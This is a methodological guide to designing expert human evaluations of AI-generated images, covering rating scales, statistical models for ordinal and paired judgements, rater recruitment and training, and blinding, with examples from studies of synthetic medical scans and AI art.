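A scale should have as many points as someone can write distinct anchors for. Five is usually enough, and seven only helps if raters can tell the extra steps apart. The ITU's eleven-point scale for specialists in video processing stays manageable because it splits the judgement in two. Raters choose one of five levels of severity, from "slightly perceptible" to "severely annoying", and whether the flaw appears "somewhere" or "everywhere", which makes ten points. The eleventh is for no perceptible flaw. On this scale, a more severe flaw in one place always counts as worse than a milder flaw everywhere, so anyone who borrows the idea should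 check that this order is right for their images.

Images can also anchor a rating scale. Sessions under the ITU's protocol for experts begin with the best example, the worst and two of middling quality, so that raters know the range before their scores count.

### "Cannot judge" answers and ties

The scale should include a "cannot judge" option for cases such as an image whose resolution is too low for a radiologist to tell whether the edge of the lung is correct. Without this option, some raters will pick the middle of the scale, and their answers will look like moderate scores. The form should also ask why the rater cannot judge, to distinguish faults in the image, such as blur, from limits in the rater's expertise.

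Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TEXTCANVASBENCH*, have a good way of reporting such answers. Their benchmark uses AI judges to check images that contain a lot of text, and each check can end in a pass, a fail or "unknown". With *P* passes, *F* fails and *U* unknowns, the share of requirements that the image meets lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{P}{P+F+U}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{P+U}{P+F+U}$$

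If an engineer finds 70 drawings correct and 20 incorrect but cannot judge 10, between 70% and 80% are correct. Dropping the 10 would give 78%, which is right only if they are correct as often as the other 90. "Does not apply" needs to be a separate option from "cannot judge". A drawing that was never meant to have labels neither passes nor fails a question about labels, so it should not count towards the score for that question.

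Paired choices raise a similar problem when a rater sees no difference. If the form forces a choice, the rater picks at random, and an even split may mean that the images look alike or that raters strongly disagree. A tie option can distinguish these cases, but raters differ in how readily they use it, and many ties leave little to analyse. In the study by Schuit and colleagues, radiologists declined to choose in about four pairs out of ten. A reasonable compromise is to force the choice and then ask whether the difference was clear or marginal. A finer scale may not be worth the effort. When Mantiuk and colleagues had observers mark on a continuous scale how much better one image was, the task took longer than a simple choice and was no more sensitive.

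### Rewriting a faulty item

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous synthesis of perfusion and ventilation images from CT*, trained a network to turn a CT scan into maps of blood flow (perfusion) and air flow (ventilation) in the lungs. Patients normally need two further scans with radioactive tracers to get these maps. Four nuclear medicine physicians saw each synthetic map beside the patient's real one and scored it on what the paper calls a five-point scale:

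- 0, "dissimilar": the quality is unacceptable
- 1, "poor": distortions are widespread
- 2, "fair": some areas are obviously off
- 3, "good": acceptable, but could be better
- 4, "excellent": close to a real clinical image
- 5, "perfect": nobody could tell it from a real clinical image

The scale is called "five-point" but has six points, so a reader who sees only the name will misread the scores. A worse problem is that the anchors switch between similarity, distortion, acceptability and realism. A crisp map that shows healthy blood flow where the patient's flow is blocked would have no visible distortion and could pass for a clinical image, but it would be wrong, and raters couldn't tell from the scale how to score it. The top anchor also makes little sense here because the physicians could see from labels which maps were synthetic. Labels alone can sway scores. ITU reports that about 30%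 of observers gave full marks to footage labelled "reference", although they scored the same footage quite differently without the label.

The physicians' scores were mostly favourable. But when two physicians had to diagnose the 18 test patients from the synthetic maps alone, each got only 9 right. Nobody tried the same task with the real maps, and the physicians had no CT scans or patient histories, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the generator. Still, a score meant to support clinical use should have been tied to errors that affect a diagnosis.

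Wang, Liu and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes showed poorly functioning regions as healthy. A better item would ask about that:

> Compare the synthetic perfusion map with the patient's own scan. What is the largest area of reduced blood flow that the synthetic map misses or invents?
>
> 1. A whole lobe or more
> 2. At least one segment, but less than a lobe
> 3. Less than a segment
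> 4. None
>
> Cannot judge (please give the reason)

A segment is a part of a lobe with its own airway and artery. The new item has fewer points, but each describes only the size of the error, and two physicians who disagree can point to the area in question. A specialist should confirm that the limits match what would change a diagnosis. A separate yes/no item can cover whether the map is clear enough to read. If realism matters, the physicians should judge it in another session, without labels.

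### Separate scores or one overall score

Neece and colleagues followed Otani's advice and had reviewers score fidelity and the match with the accident report separately, each from 1 to 5. Before scoring, the reviewers went through a checklist of errors and judged whether each image was acceptable for teaching. The checklist covered the wrong hazard, an unrealistic work site, physically impossible objects and stray marks such as watermarks.

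For images that the generator made in a single step, fidelity averaged 4.14 and the match with the report 4.07, and 81.1% of the ratings were "acceptable" or better. The images were meant to show a hazard, but reviewers marked it as inaccurate on the checklist in 37.7% of ratings. They marked this error in 93.7% of the ratings where they rejected the image and in 0.6% of those where they found it fully acceptable. These percentages imply that in about a fifth of all ratings, the reviewer marked the hazard as inaccurate but still accepted the image. The instructions allowed this if the interaction between worker and hazard was still clear. A safety trainer may or may not agree with that rule, but could not tell from the mean scores that reviewers had accepted such images.

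The checklist could be improved in two ways. Reviewers agreed much better on concrete faults, such as watermarks, than on "scene realism", and Neece and colleagues suggest splitting the broad items into narrower ones. A "yes" answer also meant that an error was absent, which a hurried reviewer could easily get backwards. Asking "Does the image show the wrong hazard?" is safer than asking whether the image is free of hazard errors.

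Adding up a checklist can hide as much as a single overall score. *RubricRL*, by Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), trains image generators with an AI judge that marks ten yes/no criteria for each prompt, and averages the marks. With equal weights, a pleasing style can offset the wrong number of objects. That may be fine for training a general-purpose generator, but an engineer would not accept an image with a reversed seal because the shading was good. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues also compute a total, but publish its four components beside it.

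If a study needs a single verdict, the researchers can list the errors that rule an image out and count the images with none of them. Alternatively, they can ask the expert, after the detailed items, whether the image is fit for a stated purpose. Either way, they should set the standard for acceptance before anyone sees the scores, as the ITU advises.

### Why averages can mislead

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means that they have an order but no fixed distances. The step from 2 to 3 may matter far more than the step from 4 to 5. An average treats all steps as equal. Here are invented scores for 100 drawings from each of two models:

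| Score | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No error | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | Cosmetic flaw | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | Harmless technical error | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | Error that could mislead a technician | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | Unusable | 0 | 0 |

Model A averages 3.5 and Model B 3.4, so A ranks higher, even though half of its drawings could mislead a technician and none of B's could. Scoring the categories 8, 7, 6, 2 and 1 would be just as valid, because it keeps them in the same order, but it would put a bigger gap between harmless and misleading errors. A would then average 5.0 and B 6.4, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

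Average scores also depend on who did the rating. Two of the six reviewers in the highway study did about 84% of the ratings, so the means largely reflect those two people's opinions. If raters see different images, a generator can score higher because lenient raters happened to get its output. Mantiuk and colleagues deal with this by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This corrects for strict raters and for raters who use only part of the scale, but it still treats the steps on the scale as equal.

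The mean is still useful. ITU requires it, with a 95% confidence interval, and when every rater scores every image and the gap between generators is large, a more careful analysis will usually lead to the same conclusion. But reports should always give the number of answers in each category next to the mean. Confidence scales from "definitely real" to "definitely synthetic" need an ROC curve instead.

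### A model for ordinal scores

The cumulative ordinal mixed model respects the order of the scores without assuming equal steps. The idea is that a rater forms an impression somewhere on a continuous line, and thresholds divide the line into categories. For the score *Y* that rater *r* gives image *i*,

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ir}\le k)}{P(Y_{ir}>k)}=\theta_k-(\beta x_i+u_i+v_r)$$

A five-point scale has four thresholds θ, one between each pair of neighbouring scores, and the software estimates them. *x* is 0 for images from Model A and 1 for images from Model B, so β is the difference between the models. The image effect *u* is how much better or worse an image is than its model's average, and the rater effect *v* is how lenient the rater is. Both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero.

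The image effect is easy to forget, but without it the analysis treats five ratings of one image as if they came from five different images, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. If both models received the same prompts, the analysis also needs a prompt effect, because some prompts are harder than others.

Suppose the software returns the following invented estimates for a new pair of models:

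| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| β (Model B compared with A) | 0.80, standard error 0.30 |
| Thresholds, from lowest to highest | −3.0, −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 |
| Standard deviation of image effects | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of rater effects | 0.6 |

The exponential of β is an odds ratio, here 2.2. For the same rater and an otherwise comparable image, the odds of a higher score are 2.2 times as great with B. The 95% confidence interval is the exponential of 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.30, or 1.2 to 4.0. B is probably better, but its advantage could be slight or large.

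Most readers find odds ratios hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them into probabilities. For a typical image and rater, the chance of a score of 3 or less with Model A is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, so the chance of a 4 or 5 is 38%. With Model B, the exponent changes from −0.5 to 0.3, and the chance of a 4 or 5 rises to 57%. The same calculation at the threshold between 2 and 3 gives an 18% chance of a 1 or 2 with Model A and 9% with Model B.

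Images from the same model vary more (standard deviation 1.0) than the two models differ on average (0.8), so B will often produce a worse image than A. A rater who is one standard deviation more lenient than average multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.8, nearly as much as switching from A to B. Three or four raters are too few to estimate reliably how much raters in general vary, so it is better to estimate each rater's leniency as an ordinary coefficient and limit the conclusions to those raters.

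A single β implies that B improves the odds by the same factor at every threshold. This would be badly wrong for the drawings in the previous table, where B received fewer 2s but never a 5. To check this assumption, the analyst can turn the scores into yes/no outcomes ("at least 3", "at least 4" and so on) and estimate β separately at each threshold. If the estimates differ widely or change sign, the analyst should report each one. A yes/no item has only one threshold, so the model becomes ordinary logistic regression with image and rater effects.

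The function `clmm` in the R package `ordinal` fits the model. Some other programs reverse the sign of β, so it is wise to check the direction against the raw counts.

### A model for paired choices

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of paired choices into a strength for each generator. If the strengths of generators *i* and *j* are *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, then

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

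Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the analyst can set one strength to 1. A generator with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four.

Suppose three models each draw 60 exploded views from the same requests, and for each request an engineer compares all three pairs of drawings. The counts are invented:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
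|---|---|---|
| A against B | 36 | 24 |
| A against C | 45 | 15 |
| B against C | 39 | 21 |

A has 81 wins in total, B has 63 and C has 36. To find the strengths, start with 1 for every model and update each in turn. The new strength is the model's total wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each opponent contributes the number of comparisons divided by the two current strengths added together. For A, the first update is

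$$p_A=\frac{81}{\frac{60}{1+1}+\frac{60}{1+1}}=1.35$$

The same step gives 1.05 for B and 0.60 for C. Repeating the updates until the ratios stop changing, then scaling the values so that C is 1, gives 2.92 for A and 1.90 for B.

According to these strengths, A should beat B 60.5% of the time (2.92 divided by 4.82), A should beat C 74.5% of the time and B should beat C 65.5% of the time. That corresponds to 36.3, 44.7 and 39.3 wins out of 60, very close to the actual counts, so one strength per model describes these results well. No single set of strengths can reproduce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the analyst should then report the three pairs separately. Mantiuk and colleagues note that cycles are common among similar images. They can also arise when raters weigh two qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, differently from pair to pair.

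The 95% confidence interval for A's chance of beating B runs from just under 50% to 70%, so 60 comparisons per pair are not quite enough to establish which is better. A's lead over C is clear, with an interval from 65% to 82%. These intervals are too narrow if a few engineers made all the choices, because one engineer's choices tend to resemble each other, and each drawing appears in two pairs. One remedy is to resample whole engineers and whole requests many times, refit the model each time and see how much the strengths vary.

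If the form allowed ties, the simplest approach is to count a tie as half a win for each model. This keeps the ranking sensible but hides how often the engineers saw no difference, so the results should include the number of ties. An extension by the statistician Roger Davidson estimates the tendency to tie along with the models' strengths, and is worth using when ties are common.

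## Recruiting and training the raters

A job title is a poor guide to whether someone can judge a synthetic image. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-generated medicine images through comparison of interpretations*, asked five medical students and five specialists in anaesthesia and pain medicine to rate the realism of real and synthetic abdominal CT and brain MRI scans. Reading such scans is not the specialists' main job, yet they could tell real from synthetic scans of both kinds, while the students could do so reliably only for brain scans. But half of the synthetic scans came from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, general-purpose image models that scored badly for realism, so the specialists' success is weak evidence that an anaesthetist would notice a misplaced tumour in a well-made scan.

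It is better to start from the judgement and work back to the person:

| What the rater must judge | Who qualifies | Title that is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chest X-ray shows a small pneumothorax | A radiologist who reads chest X-rays every week | Doctor |
| Whether the seal in a pump drawing faces the right way | An engineer who has designed or serviced this type of pump | Mechanical engineer |
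| Whether a drawing of a malformed heart is accurate | A heart surgeon, or a medical illustrator who specialises in the heart | Illustrator |
| Whether a book cover is original | An art director who commissions covers | Artist |

An eligibility rule turns this into something a recruiter can check. For the X-rays, it might read:

Raters have completed specialist training in radiology and have read chest X-rays in most weeks of the past year. They correctly judge at least 18 of 20 screening X-rays, of which ten show a small pneumothorax and ten do not. People who helped build the generator, chose images for the study or have seen the generator's output may not take part.

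The screening images should be real X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and none of them should appear in the study. Someone guessing would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts. With a screening test, however, the results apply only to radiologists who can pass it. Researchers who want to know how radiologists in general would judge the images should leave the test out.

The ready-made filters on crowdsourcing platforms select raters for reliability, not expertise. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively language models can draw, required raters to have completed 100 earlier tasks with an acceptance rate of 95%. This requirement keeps out careless workers and is fine for collecting lay opinion.

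A related talent, such as recognising faces, may not be enough to make someone a good rater. TechSpot reports that researchers from two Australian universities showed real and AI-generated faces to 36 "super-recognisers" (people exceptionally good at recognising faces) and 89 other people. The super-recognisers were only slightly better at telling the faces apart. Both groups were overconfident, so there is little point in asking candidates how good they are at spotting fakes.

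### Experience and specialism

Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh tested 182 radiologists in an online survey, published in 2026 as *Real or not real?* According to EMJ's news report on the study, *Radiologists Only Correctly Identified 75% of AI-Generated Images*, the radiologists classified 30 images as real or AI-generated and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Ten images were real, and the other 20 came from Stable Diffusion v2.1, which Cronshaw and Williams had trained further on 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan or part of the body.

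The radiologists classified a median of 77.8% of the images correctly. They identified 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did best on X-rays (91%) and ultrasound (88%), and worse on MRI (77%) and CT (70%).

Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI affected accuracy. Radiologists whose specialism matched the image were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for other radiologists. The difference was statistically significant but small, at about one extra correct answer in 26 images. It may understate the value of specialists, because nearly all the reference images showed normal anatomy and knowledge of disease probably gave them little advantage. That knowledge could help more when raters judge whether images show the right disease.

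Which image the radiologists saw affected their accuracy far more than their specialty did. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that the three most convincing fakes in the survey were all head CT scans. Radiologists correctly identified one of them 24% of the time and the next 43%. Their average confidence was about the same for synthetic images (3.50) as for real ones (3.56), although it might have been expected to drop for harder images.

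Other studies also found little benefit from experience. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports no correlation between accuracy and years of experience, though musculoskeletal radiologists did better. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, experience made little difference to how gastroenterologists labelled the images.

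All three studies are about detecting fakes, so they don't show that experience is useless for judging correctness. Beginners also make mistakes. In the study by Schuit and colleagues, less experienced radiologists took pacemakers for signs of a fake. It is therefore sensible to require completed training, and then to choose raters by their current work instead of their years in the job. Wang and colleagues report that their four radiologists were board-certified and had 20, 16, 13 and 4 years of experience. Researchers who follow this example should also report each rater's specialism and roughly how many such images the rater reads a month.

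### Why expert and lay scores are hard to compare

Members of the public have scored lower on everyday pictures than Cronshaw and Williams's radiologists did on scans. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognised 54% of AI-generated images from models released since 2025, compared with about 71% for early Midjourney models. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed results from an online Microsoft game that about 12,500 people completed in early August 2024. The players were right in 62% of roughly 287,000 judgements.

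The gap between these figures and 77.8% may not be due to expertise alone, because the radiologists and the public saw different pictures from different generators. Roca and colleagues mixed fakes that had obvious faults with more convincing ones, and used only generators from 2024 or earlier. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, made the test deliberately hard by generating several portraits for each prompt with Midjourney v7 and keeping the most realistic. The 165 people who took that test were right 54% of the time.

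Expert scores can be just as low. In *Generative AI for spatial tumor growth on MRI*, five radiology experts averaged 53% when telling real brain scans from synthetic ones. This doesn't mean they know as little about brain scans as the public does.

The share of synthetic images also affects the score. About two thirds of the images that players saw in Microsoft's game were synthetic, so a player who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%, higher than the players actually did. The same strategy would also have scored 67% in Cronshaw and Williams's survey, but only 50% in the brain scan study, where half of the images were real. Das's 54% is a different kind of figure, the share of AI-generated images that people recognised.

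To measure what expertise adds, researchers need to give experts and lay people the same images, instructions and time limit. Lee and colleagues did this with their students and specialists, but each group had only five people, which is too few to learn much about either profession.

### Training raters step by step

Experts who know their field still need to learn what the words on the form mean. Two excellent radiologists can look at a pleural line that fades out halfway and disagree about whether to call it "present". Training for a study of correctness can run like this:

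1. **Write a guide.** Two or three pages define each question and anchor, show examples and settle the borderline cases that the researchers can foresee. The guide might say, for instance, that a pleural line counts as present if the rater can follow it for at least half of its expected length.
2. **Practise on other images.** Each rater scores the same 20 or so images alone, on the same form and type of screen as in the study. The images cover the full range of quality and include real ones. They never appear in the test, and nor do other images of the same patients or from the same prompts.
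3. **Discuss the disagreements.** The organiser picks out the answers that differed most and asks the raters to explain what they saw, starting with the most junior so that nobody simply defers to the professor. The raters agree on what the words mean and the organiser adds each decision to the guide. They don't have to agree about every image.
4. **Practise again on new images.** If raters still interpret a question differently, the wording is probably at fault, and the organiser should rewrite it or drop it.
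5. **Rate independently.** From here on, the guide stays fixed and the raters don't discuss the images until everyone has finished. If a rater asks for a clarification, the organiser sends the answer to all of them.

Raters have to hold their discussion before the test because their ratings are no longer independent if they talk about the test images. Four radiologists who settle every score together produce one opinion, and their agreement doesn't show whether a fifth radiologist would share it.

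The practice round can include the right answers when the question is about correctness, but not in a real-or-synthetic test, because the answers would teach raters to recognise the generator's output.

### A hint that changed the result

In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, Higaki, Kawada and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN on 1,448 polar maps, which are round colour charts of blood flow through the heart muscle. Nine cardiologists, averaging almost 16 years of experience, each saw ten maps and judged whether each was real. They were right 61.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. When they repeated the test six months later, they were right 80.0% of the time.

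Before the second test, Higaki and colleagues told the cardiologists that the colours in the synthetic maps were a bit blurred. Correct answers rose from 55 to 72 out of 90, which are small numbers. No comparison group repeated the test without the hint, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. But practice was probably not the main reason for the improvement, because six months is a long time to remember ten small charts, and the people who repeated Pavão's test improved only slightly.

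Even so, a single sentence of advice may have been enough to make experts who couldn't tell real images from generated ones usually able to do so. Blurred colour carries no information about the patient's heart, so the second score mostly shows that the cardiologists could use a clue about this particular GAN. If a developer removed the blur, the score might fall again.

Researchers should not reveal the right answers, or even a running score, during a real-or-synthetic test, because raters' later answers would then reflect knowledge they lacked earlier. Labelled examples at the start also count as training. Higaki and colleagues showed some on the opening page of their test. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested 192 people on 240 images and reports that people adapt remarkably well after seeing a few examples.

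Teaching people to spot AI-generated images has had mixed results. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* describes a study in which Amy Dawel of the Australian National University and colleagues taught people to look for six overall qualities. AI-generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. The training nearly doubled their accuracy at spotting AI faces. The researchers avoided teaching glitches such as misshapen ears because the next version of a generator may not produce them.

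In the student thesis *Is it AI?*, Ederer randomly assigned 192 people to training or no training and found that training had virtually no effect on overall accuracy. The effects ran in opposite directions for different categories of image, so a gain in one may have offset a loss in another. Anyone who trains raters to spot fakes should also report their accuracy on real images, because training can simply make people more suspicious of all images.

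### When not to train

Training raters to spot fakes is a mistake if the aim is to learn how professionals react without it. AuntMinnie reports that Cronshaw and Williams warn that fake images in patient records could lead to misdiagnosis and inappropriate treatment. To estimate that risk, researchers need radiologists who haven't been taught to spot fakes, since hardly any working radiologists will have been. The organiser should explain only how to use the form and let raters practise on unrelated images, such as hand X-rays before a study of chest X-rays, without telling them which answers were right.

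Training affects whether raters notice errors in content. An engineer whose rating guide includes "check which way the seal faces" will check it. In an ordinary review of a manual, the engineer might not, and a drawing with the seal backwards would go to print. Trained raters therefore give a better estimate of how many drawings contain errors, while untrained raters show how many errors an ordinary review would miss.

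A study that needs both untrained and trained ratings can collect the untrained ones first, then train half of the raters and give everyone a new set of images. The untrained half shows how much of any improvement comes from practice or easier images, a comparison that Higaki and colleagues lacked.

### Judging creative work

Because creative work has no correct answer to score against, researchers often use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile published in 1982. *Estimating Image Creativity* (2026) explains that the technique defines a product as creative if observers see it as creative. The observers can be experts or lay people, depending on the goal. In Amabile's procedure, judges who know the field rate the works independently, in different random orders, and compare them with one another rather than with an ideal. They also rate other qualities,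 such as technical skill, so that researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure something different.

The judges receive no definition of creativity and no training to align their scores. This is the opposite of the procedure for correctness, because the technique relies on agreement between people who formed their opinions separately. If the organisers first taught the judges what to reward, agreement would show only that the judges had followed their training.

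Many studies adapt the technique for lay raters. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) had 255 people score drawings online. Each person saw 120 drawings from a set of 1,000 made by visual artists, non-artists and Stable Diffusion, without learning where they came from. The artists scored highest. Stable Diffusion scored lowest when its prompt contained no human idea, but came close to the non-artists when it did.

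The raters in that study scored liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity separately, but a single factor explained 81.8% of the variation in their scores. They apparently gave high originality scores mostly to drawings they liked. That is acceptable if the question is how the public responds to drawings. But a publisher who wants to know whether a cover idea is new should ask art directors, who have seen thousands of covers.

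Experts may also agree more than crowds do. In *Pencils to Pixels* (2025), two experts scored drawings by children, adults and AI with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.82. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.66 for 992 DALL-E 3 pictures, and the researchers calculated the final scores with a statistical model that allows for harsh and lenient raters. Crowd workers for *PainterBench* reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25 for creativity. The gap between 0.82 and 0.25 is smaller than it looks, because the first figure is for the average of two experts' scores and the second is for individual raters. Averages over many crowd ratings can still distinguish between models. But if a panel of five art directors barely agrees, the researchers should report the lack of consensus instead of publishing the mean.

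### Study authors as raters

People who built a generator want it to do well and know what its images tend to look like. Even an honest author may recognise a synthetic image by a familiar smudge. Authors can write the guide, pilot the form and remove broken images, but outsiders should provide the ratings that support the paper's claims.

*An Embodied Companion for Visual Storytelling* (2026), which presents a system that illustrates stories, recruited five curators, a collector and an artist who works with robots as outside raters. They were well chosen, but they received a portfolio of the system's output and videos of the system at work. They therefore knew what they were rating, and their scores may partly reflect their opinion of the project.

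Some specialisms are so small that the only qualified raters are the authors or their close colleagues. In that case, the paper should name the authors who rated images and give the results with and without their scores. It should also say whether any rater had seen the real images before, for example while treating the patients.

### Pay

The fee should cover training as well as rating. Rating 200 images takes almost four hours at the earlier estimate of 70 seconds to read an image and answer six yes/no questions, and training could easily add two more. Paying by the hour or by the session is safer than paying by the image, which rewards haste. In Pavão's test, people spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image, and slower answers were more often correct.

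A bonus for correct answers suits a study of how well experts can detect fakes when they try hard, but it would spoil a study of how they behave in everyday work. Nobody's pay should depend on whether the generator scores well, and the paper should state what the raters received.

Researchers also need to decide in advance when they will discard a rater's answers. *PainterBench* excluded three people who gave every drawing the same rating. That rule could wrongly exclude experts, since a radiologist who passes every image may be right. A fairer method is to plant a few unmistakable errors among the images and exclude raters who miss most of them.

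### Attitudes to AI

An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may mark down anything that looks synthetic, while an enthusiast may be too forgiving. An invitation to "help us evaluate AI-generated illustrations" can make this worse because it will attract people with strong views on AI. Asking people to "help us evaluate medical illustrations" is more likely to attract those who care about medical illustration. An ethics committee may require the researchers to explain the full purpose afterwards.

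Questions about AI should come after the last rating, because they reveal what the study is about. *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024) never told evaluators that AI might have produced some of the work, and asked about their AI use and attitudes to AI only in a final questionnaire. Rondini and colleagues gave their raters a questionnaire first, but it measured how strongly the raters respond to art.

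It helps to ask raters how often they use image generators, whether the generators have affected their income and whether they suspected that some of the images were synthetic. Researchers can then check whether critics of AI scored synthetic images lower, relative to real ones, than other raters did. They should not exclude the critics, because if half of all medical illustrators dislike AI, a panel without any of them would not represent the profession.

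## Blinding the raters

An illustrator who dislikes image generators can mark down their output only after recognising it. Blinding makes recognition harder. Researchers usually think first of hiding each image's source, but they can also hide several other things:

| What to hide | What this prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The source of each image | Raters scoring their opinion of AI instead of the image | Work to remove clues, and no labelled original for comparison |
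| Which model made it | Favouring a famous model, or the researchers' own | Someone has to keep the key and decode the answers |
| The share of synthetic images | Raters adjusting their answers to reach an expected number | Raters assume a share anyway, often half |
| The purpose of the study | Raters hunting for fakes when they should be reading images normally | Closer ethical review and a debriefing, and it works only once per rater |
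| The hypothesis | Raters helping the researchers get the result they hope for | Almost nothing |
| Other raters' answers | Deferring to a senior colleague | Misunderstandings can go unnoticed until the end |

Few studies need all six. Wang and colleagues hid the source, the model, the prompting method and the share of synthetic images from their four radiologists. They could not hide the purpose, because they asked whether each X-ray was synthetic. They also gave the radiologists the patient's age and sex, the disease and a matching finding with every image. That is acceptable in a test of detection, but it would reveal the answer in a test of whether images show the right disease.

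Raters can know that an image is synthetic and still not know which model made it. *Virtual immunohistochemistry for ER and PR prediction in breast cancer histopathology* tests software that predicts how a tissue sample would look with a stain for hormone receptors. For each of 30 cases, two pathologists saw the real stained tissue and two synthetic versions, labelled A and B, each from a different model. The researchers shuffled the letters for every case and withheld the key until the analysis. A pathologist who distrusts AI might score both versions low, but this would not favour either model.

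Hiding other raters' answers is easy if everyone works alone. In *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, two radiologists looked for tubes and catheters on 377 chest X-rays. Neither could see the other's answers until both had submitted their forms, and each saw the images in a different random order. They also had no access to the answer key or the AI models' answers.

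The word "blinded" reveals little about what raters knew, so a list of what was hidden from them is more informative. In *Clinical evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence-based image processing algorithm*, 13 doctors compared X-ray footage of blood vessels in side-by-side pairs. The researchers randomised the sides and hid the processing method. But all the doctors had already seen an introduction to the technology with example images, and four had helped to collect the data, so some may have recognised the new method by its look. *Phantom studies in medical imaging (PSMI)*, a guide to research with test objects that stand in for patients, recommends hiding the equipment, the scanning protocol and the reconstruction settings.

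### Hiding the purpose, then revealing it

Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues used two levels of blinding in a March 2026 study in *Radiology*. According to RSNA, the journal's publisher, 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries took part, with 0 to 40 years of experience. They judged 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic.

In the first phase, the radiologists did not know what the study was about. They assessed the image quality of 154 X-rays of various body parts and gave diagnoses. Half of the X-rays were real and half came from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. When the researchers asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated.

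Tordjman and colleagues then told the radiologists the study's purpose and asked them to classify each X-ray as real or synthetic. Average accuracy was 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. The total of 264 images implies that this phase reused the same 154 X-rays, which the radiologists had already examined.

The third phase used 110 chest X-rays, half of them from RoentGen. Average accuracy was 70%, not significantly different from the 75% for GPT-4o images. RSNA's press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of individual accuracy in this phase. But the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives the same two numbers as the 95% confidence interval for the average. RSNA probably mistook the interval for a range.

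The 41% is even easier to misread, because it is a share of radiologists, whereas the 75% is the share of answers that were correct. *fake x rays fool doctors computers* (2026), an anonymous blog post, reports that mean accuracy "rose to 75%" once the radiologists knew about the synthetic images, as if it had been 41% before. RSNA's own wording makes this mistake easy, because it says that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images" without specifying that this is 41% of the radiologists.

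The first phase did not ask for the source of each image, so it did not measure accuracy. The 41% is the share of radiologists who mentioned AI, and reading it as accuracy would wrongly suggest that they did worse than guessing. A radiologist who became suspicious of one X-ray counts the same as one who could have picked out all 77 fakes. The ten who did not mention AI may have seen odd features and blamed the equipment. With only 17 radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from about 22% to 64%.

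The 41% estimates the share of radiologists who would notice something wrong without being warned, even when half the images they see are fake. The share would probably be lower in a hospital, where fakes would presumably be rare. The 75% shows how well radiologists do when they are looking for fakes. A study that needs both figures has to test raters without warning first, because they cannot forget the study's purpose once they know it.

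### How labels and suspicion change ratings

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of a label. Each of 119 people saw 28 images, 14 labelled "AI-made" and 14 labelled "human-made". The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the pictures could not explain a consistent difference. People rated the images on qualities such as skill, emotion, complexity and likability. On average, they scored images 0.18 points lower with the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.25). The gap was 0.30 points for skill and 0.45 for how expensive the image seemed.

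The effect size was 0.51, calculated here as the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across people. The penalty was therefore small in points but fairly consistent from person to person. Adding raters tends to average out random differences between them, but it doesn't remove a prejudice they share.

Labels also affect ratings outside art. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people rated AI-generated images in social media posts 0.34 standard deviations less credible when the posts carried a warning label.

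A label may change how people look at an image as well as how they score it. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces with a correct label, a wrong label or no label, and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Real and AI-generated faces produced similar brain responses. Labelled faces produced a stronger early response than unlabelled ones, and people's eyes stopped on them more often and more briefly. If labels affect people this early, asking raters to ignore them may not be enough.

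Raters' suspicion can affect their scores even when the images have no labels. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or an AI. Profiles attributed to AI were trusted less only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. If this also applies to images, telling raters that "some of these images are synthetic" could lower the scores of any image that looks slightly odd, including real ones.

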